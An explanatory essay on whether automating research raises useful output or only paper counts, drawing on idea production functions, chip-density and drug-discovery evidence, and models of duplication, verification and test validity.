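# Does automating research multiply useful results, or only the number of papers?

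## How the returns to more research are defined and measured

The returns to research are the useful results people gain by putting more labour, machines or money into it. Economists study them mainly in growth theory, because most modern accounts trace the long rise in living standards to new ideas, such as better seeds, denser computer chips and effective drugs. The subject now interests others too, because software does some of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI companies using their own systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data, and considers what would follow if such systems did all of the research. A laboratory could then get more researchers by buying more computers, and much would depend on whether useful results also increased.

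If a laboratory with ten researchers hires ninety more, its wage bill rises about tenfold, and the number of experiments and papers may too. The count of papers would look the same whether the hundred researchers made ten times as many discoveries, got in each other's way and made the same discoveries twice, or wrote ten times as many papers of the same sort as before without much improving on the laboratory's best finding.

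### Output, quality, novelty and useful output

Output is the number of things research produces, such as papers, patents, candidate drugs and lines of code. Quality is how correct and valuable a single result is. Novelty is how far a result departs from what people already know or are already trying. A result can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a careful repeat of an old experiment can have high quality but almost no novelty. Useful output, which is what people want to multiply, means results that change what people can do or reliably know. Nobody can count it directly, so researchers who study research use indirect measures.

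Of the proxies for useful results, papers are the easiest to count. Their number shows how busy a field is, but not whether the papers are right, whether anyone needed them, or whether five of them report one finding. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats papers as an input instead. Its study of cancer and heart disease measures research effort by the number of publications and results by years of life saved. The choice makes sense because a paper takes work, which may or may not lead anywhere. Patents have at least passed an examiner, but a change in patent law can alter how many patents people file without any change in the underlying research, as *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out in a survey of methods.

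Citations show that other researchers noticed a result and often that they built on it. But they take years to accumulate, they go to famous mistakes as well as discoveries, and a result in a crowded field collects more of them than an equally good result in a less active one. If a field publishes twice as many papers with reference lists of the same length, total citations also double, even if every additional paper is worthless.

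Experts can judge a result before anyone has used it, and they can rate its correctness, importance and novelty separately, which no count can do. But a specialist who needs a day to check an analysis cannot keep up with a tenfold rise in output, and one who skims will tend to judge the paper by how well it reads. Experts also disagree about importance, and their experience helps them least when an idea is unfamiliar.

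The measures that come closest to useful output are physical performance figures, such as transistors on a chip, bushels of corn per acre, or the computing power a program needs to reach a given score. Each figure misses any improvement in something it doesn't measure. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing language model for conversation and adding a simple interface. That was progress of some kind, but nobody knows how to quantify it. The measured rate of progress also depends on which figure is chosen. In the data Forethought collects, the computing power required to train a system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months for image recognition and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though the Dota analysis was rougher and covered a shorter period.

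The usual measure for a whole economy is total factor productivity, the part of growth in production that more workers, better schooling and more capital do not explain. Economists cannot observe it, so they estimate it with a model, and the result can vary greatly with the inputs. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's annual productivity growth after 1978. One is 3.6 percent and the other is roughly zero, because they use different figures for how much China produced in 1978.

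Effort is almost as hard to measure. A headcount gives novices and experts equal weight and ignores equipment. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Less able researchers earn less, so they count for less in the total. The total also depends on whose work is included. Erdil and colleagues note that for a chess program, one could count the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count grows far faster because it starts from almost nothing. The same progress can therefore yield very different estimates of research productivity, which is the rate of progress divided by the effort that produced it.

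### The idea production function

Economists tie effort to progress with an equation that they call an idea production function. The form that Erdil and colleagues survey goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level that a technology has reached, such as the density of a chip or the productivity of an economy. Its growth rate is the percentage gain per year, so a step from 100 to 110 counts for as much as a step from 1,000 to 1,100. R is current research effort, δ is a constant that sets the scale, and the two exponents are the economically important parameters. (Erdil and colleagues write I for R and θ for δ.)

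λ, the duplication parameter, fixes how much the rate of progress rises when effort rises at one moment. With λ = 1, ten times the researchers give ten times the rate. With λ = 0.5 they give 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the rate, so that each researcher now contributes less than a third of what each contributed before. With λ = 0 the new recruits might as well have stayed at home.

Nobody knows the value of λ with confidence. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 for their main results, partly because weighting people by their wages already allows for weaker recruits, and they check those results with λ = 0.75. They mention work in which λ could exceed 1 because researchers also help each other, but Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to added research inputs. Bloom and colleagues also suspect that λ is lower in the short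 run. Doubling a field's workforce within a year leads to duplicated projects and second-choice recruits. Gradual growth might avoid much of that, so a sudden multiplication of researchers is less favourable.

β, the difficulty parameter, fixes how fast further progress gets harder as A rises. If effort stays the same and A doubles, the growth rate shrinks by a factor of 2^β: it halves when β = 1 and does not change when β = 0. The combination of β = 0 and λ = 1 gives the classic growth model that Paul Romer published in 1990, in which a fixed number of researchers can keep up exponential growth for ever. The record of computer chips, where each doubling of density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, is hard to square with it.

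When the two exponents act together, adding researchers can give a laboratory a large and permanent lead while raising growth only temporarily. Suppose that λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and that A is growing by 2 percent a year when ninety recruits join the laboratory's original ten researchers. Growth jumps to 6.3 percent, but because A now rises faster, the laboratory also reaches the hard problems sooner. After 16 years A has doubled and growth has fallen to 3.2 percent. After 34 years growth is back at 2 percent, even though the laboratory still has a hundred researchers. By then A has more than tripled, whereas the original ten would have raised it by about two thirds.

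One could object that research in this example did not get harder, since with β = 1 the laboratory adds the same absolute amount to A every year and only the percentage falls. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the work of Bloom and colleagues, raises a similar objection, questioning why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title, and for medicine they switch to absolute years of life, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. So a claim that research productivity is falling has a definite meaning only if the unit of progress is known.

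### How r sums up the returns over time

Often the practical question is how much further a technology gets as people put in more effort, which neither exponent measures alone. The returns to research, r, are the number of times that A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that the effort has to be cumulative because today's technology rests on all the work so far, so a laboratory that doubles its staff overnight does not immediately double its technology. The paper counts 200 people working for a year as twice as much effort as 100 people working for a year. Performance doubles each time cumulative effort doubles if r = 1, but only each time it quadruples if r = 0.5.

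Under steady growth r equals λ/β, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let A grow at a constant rate g_A and effort at a constant rate g_R. Since the left side of the production function is constant, the right side has to be constant too. On that side R^λ grows at the rate λ · g_R, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β · g_A. These have to cancel:

λ · g_R = β · g_A, and so g_A / g_R = λ/β

When effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as effort itself. Dividing the growth rate of performance, g_A, by the growth rate of effort, g_R, therefore gives the number of times performance doubles per doubling of cumulative effort, which is r. If effort grows by 6 percent a year and performance by 3 percent, r is 0.5. The value of r matters most where better technology can itself do research, because with full automation progress speeds up only if r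 is above 1.

The shortcut can give wrong answers outside steady growth. If the research staff is constant, the production function implies that A^β rises in proportion to time. In the long run A then doubles 1/β times per doubling of cumulative effort, regardless of λ. This is because λ captures crowding among people who work at the same time, and a constant team spreads its work over the years. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a thousand researchers working for one year advance A by less than a third as much as a hundred researchers working for ten years, for the same total of researcher-years. Applying an r from a period of gradual growth to a sudden surge in research therefore assumes that this difference in crowding does not matter.

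The estimates are also uncertain. Fitting the equation's three unknowns (δ, λ and β) requires at least four observations of A, and more if the data are noisy. Erdil and colleagues report that a model using measured effort often fits the data no better than one that assumes effort has no effect. Progress and effort have both tended to rise smoothly for decades, so the data contain little information about whether one causes the other, and Erdil and colleagues do not conclude that research is useless.

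### Research as repeated draws

The production function assumes that progress gets harder. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, offered a reason. He wanted to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In his model, each piece of research draws a technique at random from a distribution in which most techniques are poor and a few are very good. Producers use only the best technique found so far, so a new one is useful only if it is better than that.

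Jones (2022) shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after K draws, the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. In his weather example, if days are independent, the chance that today is the hottest of K days is one in K. The thousandth attempt is on average as good as the first, but it has only about a one in a thousand chance of beating the best so far.

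This fits Kortum's puzzle. Suppose the number of attempts so far, K, grows by 5 percent a year. The attempts in one year then come to about 5 percent of K, and each has a 1/K chance of setting a record, so the expected number of records for one product is 0.05 a year. An economy with a thousand such products gets about fifty breakthroughs a year, however large the research staff becomes.

The value of a record depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly results become rarer as quality rises. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, each one-unit increase in quality divides the share of results that reach it by about 2.7. A Pareto distribution has a much fatter tail. With a tail exponent of 2, each doubling of quality divides that share by four. The table gives the expected best result under each distribution, and the expected number of results above a fixed threshold that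 one attempt in a hundred exceeds.

| Attempts | Results above the fixed bar | Best result, exponential tail | Best result, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.5 | 56 |

The number of results above the bar is proportional to the number of attempts. The equal-odds rule, the claim that every paper by a scientist has about the same chance of being a hit, applies this idea to careers. The best result grows more slowly. With an exponential tail, the expected best of n attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, because attempt number k sets a record with probability 1/k and, when it does, beats the old record by 1 on average. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 to the expected best, so going from 10 attempts to 1,000 raises it from 2.9 to 7.5. With the Pareto tail, a new record is on average twice the old one, and a hundred times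 the attempts give about ten times the best.

More papers of the same quality can be worth a lot or very little, depending on how people use the results. If each good result has its own use, as when a thousand factories each need a fault fixed, ten times as many attempts bring ten times the benefit. If people will use only the best result, such as the fastest method for sorting a list, the gain depends on the upper tail of the distribution of quality, which nobody has measured in advance.

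In Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, continued productivity growth requires the distribution of research results to have a fat tail, as the Pareto does. If the tail is exponential and the number of attempts grows by a constant percentage, the best result rises by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero.

Jones found another way to keep growth going. Ideas are often combinations of older ideas, as recipes are combinations of ingredients. N ingredients allow 2^N combinations, so 20 ingredients give about a million recipes and 30 give about a billion. Each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and under the exponential tail each doubling adds about 0.7 to the expected value of the best one. Most recipes are terrible, but the best one improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, so thin tails no longer stop growth.

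In the model, researchers learn the value of every recipe that their ingredients allow, so the number of evaluations has to double with each new ingredient. Jones treats the ability to process combinations as the real limit. Kortum's version implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, each of them large, while the version with thin tails implies an ever-growing flow of small ones. As evidence for the thin-tailed version, Jones shows that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. This evidence is suggestive at most, because counts of patents and papers can rise without any rise in useful output.

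### When attempts land on the same idea

In the table, every attempt finds something new, but real researchers read the same journals and often pursue the same idea. Suppose that 100 ideas are within reach and that each attempt hits one of them at random. One attempt misses a given idea with probability 0.99, and n attempts all miss it with probability 0.99^n, so the expected number of different ideas found is 100 · (1 − 0.99^n). On average, 100 attempts find about 63 ideas, 200 find about 87, and 1,000 find practically all of them, so the last 800 attempts add about 13 new ideas.

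The same arithmetic shows that λ is hard to estimate because it changes with the amount of effort, even when the field and its ideas stay the same. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the number of ideas from just under 10 to 63, or 6.6 times, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises it only 1.6 times, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2. An economist who used the first λ to predict the effect of the second tenfold increase would greatly overestimate it.

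### What proportional returns require

Ten times the effort can give ten times the useful output only if researchers don't repeat one another's attempts. Chance repetition alone wastes 37 of the first hundred attempts in the example above, and the number of different finds drops further if everyone prefers the same few ideas. Ten copies of one program that pick the same question and the same method amount to a single attempt with ten times the effort. If the researchers in the example had kept a shared list of what they had tried, a hundred attempts could have found all hundred ideas.

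There also have to be ideas left to find. If only a hundred are within reach, a shared list does nothing for the hundred-and-first attempt. In Jones's account, new ideas become ingredients for further ones, so a discovery can add to the ideas within reach. How fast this happens surely differs from field to field, and it matters more as effort grows, because a larger workforce uses up the available ideas sooner.

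Finally, someone has to recognise the good results through verification, which means checking whether a claimed result is true and worth having. The expected best of a thousand draws from the exponential distribution is 7.5, but someone has to identify that draw to benefit from it. A person who has time to examine only ten of the thousand, picked at random, can expect a best of 2.9, the same as if only ten had been drawn. With the Pareto tail, the expected best falls much further, from 56 to 5.7.

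Most of the results that pass a quick test may still be bad. If one result in a hundred is good, and the test passes every good result and 5 percent of the bad ones, it passes about 60 of 1,000 results, and 10 of those are good. Of 10,000 results it passes nearly 600, and someone then has to check them all by slower means to find the 100 good ones.

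## Computer chips: many more researchers for the same rate of progress

In the early 1970s the semiconductor industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and four decades later it still did, a pattern known as Moore's law. Chips are a good first case because this progress was steady, transistors are easy to count, and buyers kept paying for denser chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort needed to keep up this pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

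### Counting researchers from company accounts

There is no register of the people who work on transistor density, so Bloom and colleagues estimated their number from research spending. They collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, including once-important companies such as Fairchild. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which they used as the researchers' wage.

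The hardest choice is how much of each company's research to include, since firms like Toshiba and IBM also do research on other things. In 1970, 75 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were. If each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, research effort rises 8-fold instead of 18-fold. Another way of adding up the firms gives a 26-fold rise. The estimated rise would be too high if the data missed a larger share of the research in the early years than in the later ones.

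Bloom and colleagues used a constant rate of progress of 35 percent a year, the continuously compounded rate that doubles a quantity every two years (ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35). They did not model any recent slowdown, which would have strengthened their result.

### From 18 times the effort to β

If effort in 1971 counts as 1, research productivity was 35 ÷ 1 = 35 in that year and 35 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9 in 2014. Spread over 43 years, an 18-fold fall comes to

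ln 18 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percent a year

Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, which halves it about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, the 18-fold increase in researchers would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, and chip density would have been doubling about every 40 days by 2014.

Under steady growth λ · g_R = β · g_A, where g_R and g_A are the growth rates of effort and density. With λ = 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, this gives

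β = 6.8 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.2

Each doubling of density therefore divides research productivity by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so achieving the next doubling in two years takes about 15 percent more researchers. There are more than 21 doublings in 43 years, and a 15 percent increase for each one compounds to roughly the 18-fold increase in the data.

The returns to research, r, is 35 ÷ 6.8, or about 5, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. This figure does not depend on λ. With λ = 0.75, Bloom and colleagues find that productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year, which lowers β to about 0.15 and leaves the ratio λ/β unchanged.

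The same equation can be used to estimate roughly what the added researchers achieved. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, then with β = 0.2 and λ = 1, chip density would have doubled about ten times by 2014, a thousandfold gain. The actual industry put in about six times as many researcher-years and got about twice as many doublings. Because doublings compound, its chips ended up a few thousand times as dense as they would have been with the smaller workforce. By this measure the extra effort produced a large gain, although a researcher in 2014 contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

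Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research because many industries use computers and demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the rising cost of each doubling.

### Crops, medicine and firms

Chips are an unusually favourable case. The table compares them with other results from the 2017 version of the study by Bloom and colleagues. It has no β for medicine because the study measures medical progress in years of life saved, not in percentages.

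| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Research productivity, change per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 times | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 times | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3 times | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5 times | −0.6% | – |
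| Heart disease, clinical trials only | 1968–2011 | 24 times | −7.2% | – |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 3.8 times | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23 times | −5.3% | 3.4 |

Research productivity fell a little faster in chips than in the whole US economy, yet β is 17 times as high for the economy, because chip density grew by 35 percent a year and the economy's total factor productivity by about 1.5 percent. Under steady growth with these values of β, when research effort doubles, chip density rises 32-fold, the economy's productivity rises by about 23 percent, and corn yields rise by about 10 percent (counting seed research only). Productivity in chip research fell so quickly because companies rapidly expanded that research.

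Some of the gap comes from the choice of units. If the usefulness of a chip rose only with the square root of its transistor count, the same history would give a β of about 0.4. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, replaced density with the total factor productivity of semiconductor manufacturing and got a β of 0.3. Using two other wage series left the β for density at 0.2. Chips still look favourable, but the exact ratio between one field's β and another's means little.

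The crop figures depend heavily on which research is counted. Adding work on pesticides and weedkillers cuts the rise in effort for corn from 23-fold to 5.3-fold, and for cotton it turns a decline in research productivity into an increase. Productivity also didn't decline steadily in every field. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s, then the gain associated with each published clinical trial fell from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people to just over one year by 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder.

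The evidence from firms is broader but weaker. Research productivity rose in only about 12 percent of the 469 companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow over three decades. But sales can grow for many reasons besides research, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those decades and set any growth below 1 percent to 1 percent, the average decline in research productivity hardly changed.

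### Does the result depend on what counts as one idea?

The Equitable Growth commentary by the economist Brad DeLong questions percentage growth as the benchmark. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how much the productivity estimate depends on that choice. The number of transistors added to a chip per year was more than a million times greater in 2014 than in 1971. If one idea means a fixed number of added transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold.

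For chips, percentage growth seems a better measure of progress than the number of transistors added. Guzey and colleagues quote figures of 3,500 transistors on a chip in 1973 and 134,000 in 1982. Adding 3,500 transistors would have doubled the number on the first chip but increased the number on the second by less than 3 percent, and few buyers would have valued the two improvements equally.

The case for absolute units is stronger for crops, since an extra bushel feeds as many people whatever the yield was before. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields rose along a straight line, yet Bloom and colleagues measured them in percentages. But research productivity still fell when measured in bushels. If the yearly gain in bushels stayed constant while research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold, productivity fell 23-fold, compared with 52-fold in the original calculation.

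Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues choose the unit to suit the historical trend, measuring progress in percentages for chips and in years of life for medicine. If the unit makes past progress look constant, research productivity has to fall by the same factor as effort rises. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas in general are getting harder to find. It matters less for someone deciding how many researchers to hire to keep up a given pace, which for chips still takes many times more researchers than it did in 1971.

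### Did the researchers get worse?

Guzey and colleagues also try to explain away the 18-fold rise. They begin with the 8-fold estimate, which counts only semiconductor research, and halve it to 4 by assuming that half of that research now goes into solar cells, sensors and other uses of semiconductors. Next they suppose that the best people moved into software, so that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and produced a quarter as many ideas, which leaves no increase. Finally, they assume that ageing, bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard, so the number of researchers needed falls by half.

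Only the step from 18 to 8 uses measured data. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant, and offer the exercise to show how fragile the estimate is. The steps about talent and bureaucracy give a different reason for the decline in output per researcher, but they still imply that it happened, since a company that hires weaker people into a slower organisation gets less from each of them.

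The blog Nintil raises a similar possibility, that some companies got worse at research while ideas got no harder to find. It points to Intel, whose own research effort rose 347-fold. That increase probably reflects Intel's growth more than its skill at research, because in 1971 the company accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

The effect of automating this research depends partly on why progress per researcher declined. A company could run as many copies of its best AI system as it could pay for, and the thousandth copy would be as able as the first. If the decline came from hiring weaker researchers, automation could remove that cause. But if the remaining improvements in density are harder to find, every copy would face the same difficulty.

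### New fields and new patents

A study of one technology can also miss the arrival of the next. Guzey and colleagues note that an economist in an earlier century would have had to study gears or vacuum tubes, and could not have known that transistors would replace them. Research might get harder within every technology while new technologies keep up the overall rate of discovery. Bloom and colleagues reply with figures for the whole economy, which should include the effect of new technologies. Research effort there rose 23-fold without any lasting acceleration in productivity growth.

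That reply relies on total factor productivity, which is a poor measure of innovation. Guzey and colleagues point out that this productivity fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. So the estimate of β for the economy, 3.4, is much less reliable than the estimate of 0.2 for chips.

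In 2026 economists still disagree about the general claim. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes the decline in research productivity as disputed, partly because the measurements may be flawed and ideas may be getting cheaper to produce. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, the most detailed recent challenge, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched US patents to census records of American firms from 1977 onwards. This let them study how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth.

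They found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. The figure fell among publicly traded companies, which earlier studies had relied on, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Quality-adjusted counts rose in both groups. One such count covers breakthrough patents, whose wording has little in common with earlier patents but a lot in common with later ones.

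Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents change with its research spending. In the late 1970s, a doubling of spending was associated with about 20 percent more patents, and in the most recent years with about 39 percent more. These are correlations, and even the later increase is far from proportional. But the increase has grown over time, whereas we would expect it to shrink if ideas were getting harder to find.

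Fort and colleagues found that the link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. They argue that it would have weakened if firms were now filing more patents for less valuable ideas. In their data, other influences held growth back, especially after 2002. One possible reason they mention is that firms now gain less from one another's ideas. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the ideas that matter most for growth may not be patented.

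This challenge doesn't undermine the chip estimate, which compares spending directly with density and doesn't count ideas. Fort and colleagues do question the explanation, objecting that one can always match the data by choosing a new β for each field and period. The β of 0.2 therefore summarises what happened to chips but doesn't show that the growing stock of earlier ideas caused it. Their results also show that patents per dollar can rise for decades without the economy growing any faster.

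### Why harder ideas need not bring stagnation

Although each doubling needed more research, chip density kept growing at the same rate. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay for the Roots of Progress website, argues that readers outside economics often miss this. The essay draws on Paul Romer's observation that any number of people can use an idea at once. Every factory can use a new method for making denser chips, so the benefit of a discovery grows with the number of users. Progress can then continue at a steady percentage rate as long as research effort also grows steadily.

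In the chip industry, effort growing by 6.8 percent a year supported 35 percent annual growth in chip density. If effort had grown by only 3.4 percent a year, density growth would eventually have settled at about 17 percent a year, a doubling every four years. If effort had not grown, density would still have increased, but each doubling would have taken about 15 percent longer than the last. After ten doublings, the next one would have taken about four times as long as the first.

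Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort across the whole American economy has to double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from the 1930s, partly because a larger share of people went into research. That share cannot rise forever, and once it stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population unless machines take on more of the research.

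## Drug discovery: faster screening and fewer drugs per dollar

In the 1980s, drug companies began automating how they made candidate molecules and ran the first laboratory tests on them, and both steps became many times faster. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell about a hundredfold. This is the closest precedent for the automation of research that AI companies now propose, because machines took over skilled work at a stage where people expected faster work to produce more drugs.

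### How companies made and tested more compounds

A medicinal chemist working by hand makes one compound at a time, perhaps 50 to 100 a year. Combinatorial chemistry makes many at once from interchangeable parts. Suppose a molecule has three positions, with 20 possible parts for each. The chemist attaches the first 20 parts to tiny beads in 20 separate flasks, mixes all the beads, divides them among 20 flasks again and adds a different second part to each flask. After a third round, the chemist has made 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 different compounds with only 60 reactions. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the method let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, which would mean tens of thousands.

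High-throughput screening is the automated testing of collections of chemical compounds. A company first chooses a target, usually a protein that it believes contributes to a disease. Robots put a little of each compound into a separate well on a plastic plate, then add the protein and a chemical that changes colour or glows if the compound blocks the protein. A detector reads the plate, and chemists try to improve the compounds that worked. Only then does anyone test them on animals and people. Pereira and Williams (2007), in *Origin and Evolution of High Throughput Screening*, report that Pfizer tested 800 compounds a week in 1986 and 7,200 a week by 1989. According to Scannell and colleagues, the cost of testing a collection against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

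### Eroom's law

Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Over the whole period, it fell about a hundredfold. They named the trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. The trend also held when they allowed for a delay of several years between spending and approval.

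Part of their data came from Munos (2009), who traced the roughly 1,200 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950, about 20 a year on average, to the companies behind them. He found that companies' output had stayed essentially constant despite their attempts to raise it. Nearly all of the decline in drugs per dollar therefore comes from higher spending. Unlike the decline in chip research, this one doesn't depend on measuring progress in percentages.

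Counting approvals gives a cure the same weight as a minor variation on an existing drug. The heart disease figures from Bloom and colleagues count years of life instead, and they also show a decline.

Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes. They called one the "better than the Beatles" problem because a new drug has to compete with all the good older ones, much as a new song would struggle if the whole Beatles catalogue were free and nobody tired of it. Another is cautious regulators, who demand more evidence after each safety scandal and seldom relax the rules. Companies also tended to spend more on research, adding staff and projects, because they thought this would bring returns. Finally, they overestimated how much basic biology and brute-force screening would improve a molecule's chances of succeeding in patients.

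The decline stopped around 2010. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell describes a modest rise in drugs per dollar since then, but says the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Many recent drugs treat rare diseases or narrow subtypes of cancer, so the benefit to patients has probably risen less than the number of drugs. The recovery has also been uneven. The FDA approved only 37 new drugs in 2022, the fewest since 2016. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) counts 79 new active substances that reached patients worldwide in 2025, but development took as long as at any time in the past decade.

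### Why a better test can be worth more than a larger search

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of how so much more screening could produce so little. It centres on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of drug candidates matches their ranking by the outcome that matters, such as success in patients. They measure it as a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. A test can give the same result every time and still have low validity. Repeating it reduces random error but doesn't correct for the differences between a protein in a well and a sick person.

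A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose that the true values of the candidates and their test scores both follow normal distributions, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them is ρ, a candidate with a score of y has an expected true value of ρ · y. A company that develops only the top scorer among n candidates can therefore expect a true value of

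ρ × (expected best score among n candidates)

The best of 100 candidates is expected to score about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. If the correlation between test scores and true quality is 0.5, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real and the rest comes from flaws in the test.

| Correlation with the truth | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
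|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.77 | 1.93 | 2.50 | 2.97 |

At a correlation of 0.5, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected true value from 1.25 to 1.93. A company could get the same improvement with the original 100 candidates by raising the correlation to about 0.77. If the correlation fell to 0.33 while the company expanded its search from 100 to 10,000, the expected true value would stay about the same.

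Scannell and Bosley find a stronger effect than in the example above, where raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as having between four and five times as many candidates. In much of the range they examine, a change of 0.1 in the correlation matters more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates, and it can sometimes offset a hundredfold change.

The results differ because Scannell and Bosley calculate the share of selected candidates that would succeed, rather than the expected value of a single winner. In their model, a company keeps every candidate whose score exceeds a cutoff, and a drug succeeds only if its true value exceeds a second, fixed threshold. Testing more candidates lets the company set a stricter cutoff.

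Suppose one candidate in a hundred is good enough, and the company keeps the top one in 10,000 by test score. With a correlation of 0.5, the model implies that about 34 percent of the candidates kept would succeed. Ten times the throughput lets the company keep only the top one in 100,000, which raises the share to about 46 percent. Raising the correlation to 0.6 instead gives about 52 percent. With a very poor test, one with a correlation of 0.1, even a hundredfold increase in throughput raises the share only from about 2.6 to 3.3 percent.

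Adding mediocre tests is a poor substitute for using a good one. Scannell and Bosley compare a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with outcomes in patients to three successive tests that each have a correlation of 0.6, where every test passes the top tenth of candidates. A company would have to screen 14 candidates for each success with the single test and 70 with the three. An extra test can lower the share of successes if it agrees closely with the first test but correlates only weakly with outcomes in patients.

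### Did the tests get worse, or did the bar rise?

The model shows that a small loss of predictive validity could cancel a large gain in throughput. Scannell and Bosley offer it as a hypothesis, not a demonstration, that this happened. They concede that estimates of predictive validity are educated guesses at best, because nobody can put thousands of compounds through several laboratory tests and then test them all in patients.

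Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests may have become worse at predicting success in patients because the good ones stop being needed. A good test soon leads to a good treatment, and companies then have less reason to work on that disease. They move on to diseases for which only poor tests exist, and keep using those tests because they have nothing better. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that managers favoured simple tests on single proteins because throughput is easier to measure and report than validity. In the mid-20th century, researchers often tried compounds on patients quite early. They tested few compounds and often ran poor experiments, but they observed the effects on patients directly.

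The reasons drugs fail give this account some indirect support. *Sources & Evidence*, a compilation on the Deep Phenotype blog, cites work by Kola and Landis on failures caused by how the body absorbs and processes a drug. These problems accounted for about 40 percent of failures in 1991 and about 10 percent in 2000, after companies introduced fast laboratory tests for them. Failures because the drug did not treat the disease showed no such improvement. Automated screening seems to have helped where the laboratory test resembled the real problem, although a cause's share can also shrink because other failures become more common.

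Stricter regulators and better existing drugs could produce much the same pattern by raising the standard a new drug has to meet. In the numerical example, if one candidate in 100,000 is good enough instead of one in 100, the share of successes falls from 34 percent to less than half a percent, even though the test is unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from a rising failure rate whether the tests got worse or the standards got higher. Scannell and Bosley accept that old drugs reduce the value of new ones, but point out that this does not in itself make new ones harder to discover.

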